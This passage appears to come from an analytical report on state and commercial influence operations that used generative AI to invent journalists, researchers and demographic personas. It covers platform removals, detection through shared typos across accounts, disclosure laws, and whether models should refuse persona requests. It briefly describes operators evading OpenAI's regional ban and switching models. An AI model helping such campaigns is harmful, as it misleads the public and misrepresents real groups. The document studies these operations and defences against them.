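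The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States to online publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One outlet had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. ChatGPT improved the drafts and helped prepare the pitches. It also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these got few likes, views or replies.

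The same operators used the same model for both the articles and the comments. An editor's decision to publish the articles gave them an audience and some credibility. The comments were also fluent but had neither, though this comparison comes from only one campaign.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local people, who produced much of what the centre published and apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operators also used ChatGPT to update their bosses.

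OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. In September, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* described a similar case, in which a Russia-linked group had used ChatGPT to build a research institute, with papers and a list of real experts who had never agreed to be listed. Its posts reached few people.

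Demographic identities in these cases appeared mainly on video, where viewers immediately see a person's apparent race and sex. The clearest example of a language model inventing such identities in text is probably still the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, which the public knows about because the researchers told the moderators. Similar text operations may be rare or just hard to detect.

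### How much the known cases can show

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The cases above don't settle that question. A platform may count a play when someone scrolls past after a few seconds, and may count many plays from one person. Even a viewer who watches to the end may not believe the video, or may already have agreed with it.

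To measure persuasion, researchers would need to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not. The Zurich researchers could at least compare their comments with other people's replies, but outsiders who discover a campaign afterwards have no such comparison.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they include only operators who were caught. Careless operators are probably easier to catch, as are large campaigns, which leave more evidence. The most convincing impersonators may be missing altogether. A company such as OpenAI can observe only what people do with its own services, so it learns little about operators who run open-weight models on their own computers. The cases also do not show which groups impersonators imitate most, because several investigations set out to find artificial personas of Black women and were unlikely to find those of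 rural conservatives.

The evidence has gaps, but it supports the view that fake members of groups can get millions of views, occasionally mislead journalists and take customers' money. It is unknown whether they change many votes or political opinions.

### What developers and platforms do

Developers ban some uses in their policies and close the accounts of people who break the rules. OpenAI closed the Russian and Iranian accounts. By June 2026, it had also banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China, according to its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. One group had generated comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills.

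Bans inconvenience operators more than they stop them. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the Russian operators got around this by disguising their location. Operators can also switch to another company's models. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

Rules about content, by contrast, can miss videos that seem harmless one at a time. After people made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI stopped Sora users from copying his likeness. Its policy for Sora also banned slurs and graphic violence, and Google prohibited hate speech and misinformation in videos made with its generator, Veo 3. Companies can recognise a famous face or a slur fairly easily, but a video of an invented woman boasting about food benefits may contain neither, and may look harmless until thousands of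 similar ones appear.

Platforms can label or remove what the developers let through, but so far they have often acted only after others investigated. The news site Indicator lists 14 accounts of undisclosed AI influencers that Meta removed after the site's reporters exposed them. By then, the accounts had more than 3 million followers. Meta, TikTok and YouTube also removed 19 accounts featuring artificial doctors. In June, *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* (Hill, 2026) reported that the two platforms were taking steps against AI influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent.

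Removal does not seem to be keeping up with the number of false accounts. TikTok banned around 20 accounts in March, while Jeremy Carrasco of Riddance said his team was finding up to 100 of the false small-business accounts each day. These are different kinds of account, but TikTok has to deal with both. All 293 accounts in the Canadian network were still active on November 11, a week after Steel's team had stopped collecting videos.

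Automatic labels did no better against that network. TikTok labelled as AI-generated only 4 percent of the videos made from real creators' footage, and the operators disclosed nothing themselves. Sora videos carry a visible moving watermark, but a watermark helps only if the tool adds one and viewers notice it. Better labelling would not stop people from sharing videos they know are fake, as one user did with a SNAP video. In the experiment on AI-written messages, labels also did not make policy arguments less persuasive, though they may matter more for personal testimony.

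### Catching impersonators through repetition

Covert impersonation is easier to detect by comparing accounts than by reading a single post. Steel's team connected the Canadian network by tracing the same formats, titles, captions and typing errors across accounts. Each video might have passed as one person's opinion, but hundreds of people are unlikely to make the same typing error independently.

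The advantage grows quickly with the size of an operation, because the number of pairs of accounts to compare rises roughly with the square of the number of accounts:

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

A small operation can escape detection when a large one with the same habits would be caught, because more accounts form many more pairs that an investigator could match. Ten accounts form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 293 form 42,778. Suppose, for illustration, that any two accounts in an operation have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a revealing phrase. An investigator would probably find no match among ten accounts, but could expect about five among 100 and 43 among 293.

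The number of innocent matches grows in the same way. A million genuine accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a billion would still produce about 500 false alarms. Real people also repeat each other deliberately, for example when a campaign group gives its supporters a message to post. Investigators need several kinds of evidence before they can accuse anyone, which is why posting times, registration details and reused footage mattered in the Canadian case.

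Chat models tend to repeat phrases, which helps investigators somewhat. But many genuine people now ask a chat assistant to tidy up their posts, and their writing will share some of those phrases. Repeated wording may show that two people used the same model, but not that either of them lied about being Black or Canadian. A platform that removed accounts on this evidence alone would silence some real members of the groups it meant to protect, perhaps especially people writing in a second language.

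Accounts in a coordinated campaign often promote each other, but the Russian accounts posing as Black Americans almost never did. A search for mutual promotion would have missed them, so platforms also need to look for other kinds of repetition.

### What disclosure laws require

The European Union and several American states now require people or companies to disclose some uses of AI. The table lists four laws relevant to impersonation.

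| Law | Who has to act | What it covers | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers, and people who use AI professionally | Chatbots, deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text needs no label if a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| California's bot law, in force since 2019 | Anyone who uses an automated account to mislead people | Attempts to sell something or influence a vote | An account may not count as a bot if a person does the posting |
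| California's AI Transparency Act | Developers of generators with over a million monthly users | Images, video and audio | It leaves out text |
| New York's law on synthetic performers | Advertisers | Artificial people in advertisements | It leaves out political opinion and entertainment |

The EU's duties apply from August 2, 2026, although the European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks. California's AI Transparency Act has the same start date, and New York's law took effect in June 2026.

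Of these laws, New York's best fits the case of the artificial owner of a belt-buckle business, because it covers performers who resemble no identifiable person. The EU defines deepfakes more narrowly, requiring a resemblance to existing people, objects, places, entities or events, so a court might decide that an invented woman in an invented shop falls outside the definition. The EU's duty to label deepfakes also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which could include somebody making SNAP videos as a hobby.

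The exception for edited text might have covered the Iranian articles, if the outlets' editors reviewed them and took responsibility for them. The exception is reasonable for a newspaper that uses AI to polish its prose, because the editor knows who wrote the article. Here, the editors had apparently believed that the invented journalists were real.

Someone whose face appears in a fake video may have a further remedy, because many American states give people some control over the commercial use of their likeness. Ashley Hetherington can point to an original recording. Black women as a group have no comparable right over how a generic Black woman is portrayed, however insulting the portrayal.

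A more basic limit is that disclosure laws cover the use of AI, not the truth of the claimed identity. An operator who pretends to be Black but writes every post by hand would comply with all four laws, as the Russian agency's employees could have done. It is also hard to enforce the laws against operators who live abroad and use false names. In practice, the laws put the most pressure on developers and legitimate advertisers, who can be located and have something to lose.

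### Should models refuse to take on identities?

Developers could go further and make their models refuse every request to speak as a member of a demographic group. The case for this is strongest for casual users. Many people who made viral fakes used a consumer app to get quick attention or money, and some would have given up if the app had refused.

Determined operators would lose much less, because they could run an open-weight model themselves or write by hand. Often the model would not refuse them anyway, because their requests need not mention an identity. The Iranian operators who asked ChatGPT to improve an article, for example, could have added the false name later without its help.

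Researchers would lose much more, because they could no longer use commercial models to test a questionnaire on simulated respondents, which is one of the safer uses of simulation. They also could not check whether those models stereotype people, since every experiment that revealed flattening or caricature began by asking a model to answer as somebody. Sandoval and colleagues already got some refusals when they asked for African American English.

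Refusals would also harm fiction, though less visibly. A novelist may need dialogue for a Kenyan teacher or a blind cook, and readers know that a novel's characters are invented. The EU AI Act accordingly lets artists and satirists disclose deepfakes in a way that does not spoil the work. If developers blocked impersonation only of groups they considered sensitive, writers who rely on these tools would find it easiest to create characters from majority groups.

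Developers can seldom tell from a single prompt whether its author is a novelist, a pollster or a propagandist. All three might ask for a paragraph by a Black man who opposes Black Lives Matter, but only the propagandist needs to publish it as a real man's testimony. Developers therefore have better grounds for acting on a pattern of behaviour, such as a user who produces hundreds of supposedly independent comments and then reports their reach to a manager. This approach requires developers to examine what users write, and it cannot be used on models that run on private computers.

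In those cases, the last place to intervene is the platform where the text appears. The platform can check whether hundreds of accounts share an operator without judging whether each one sounds convincingly Black, rural or Kenyan.
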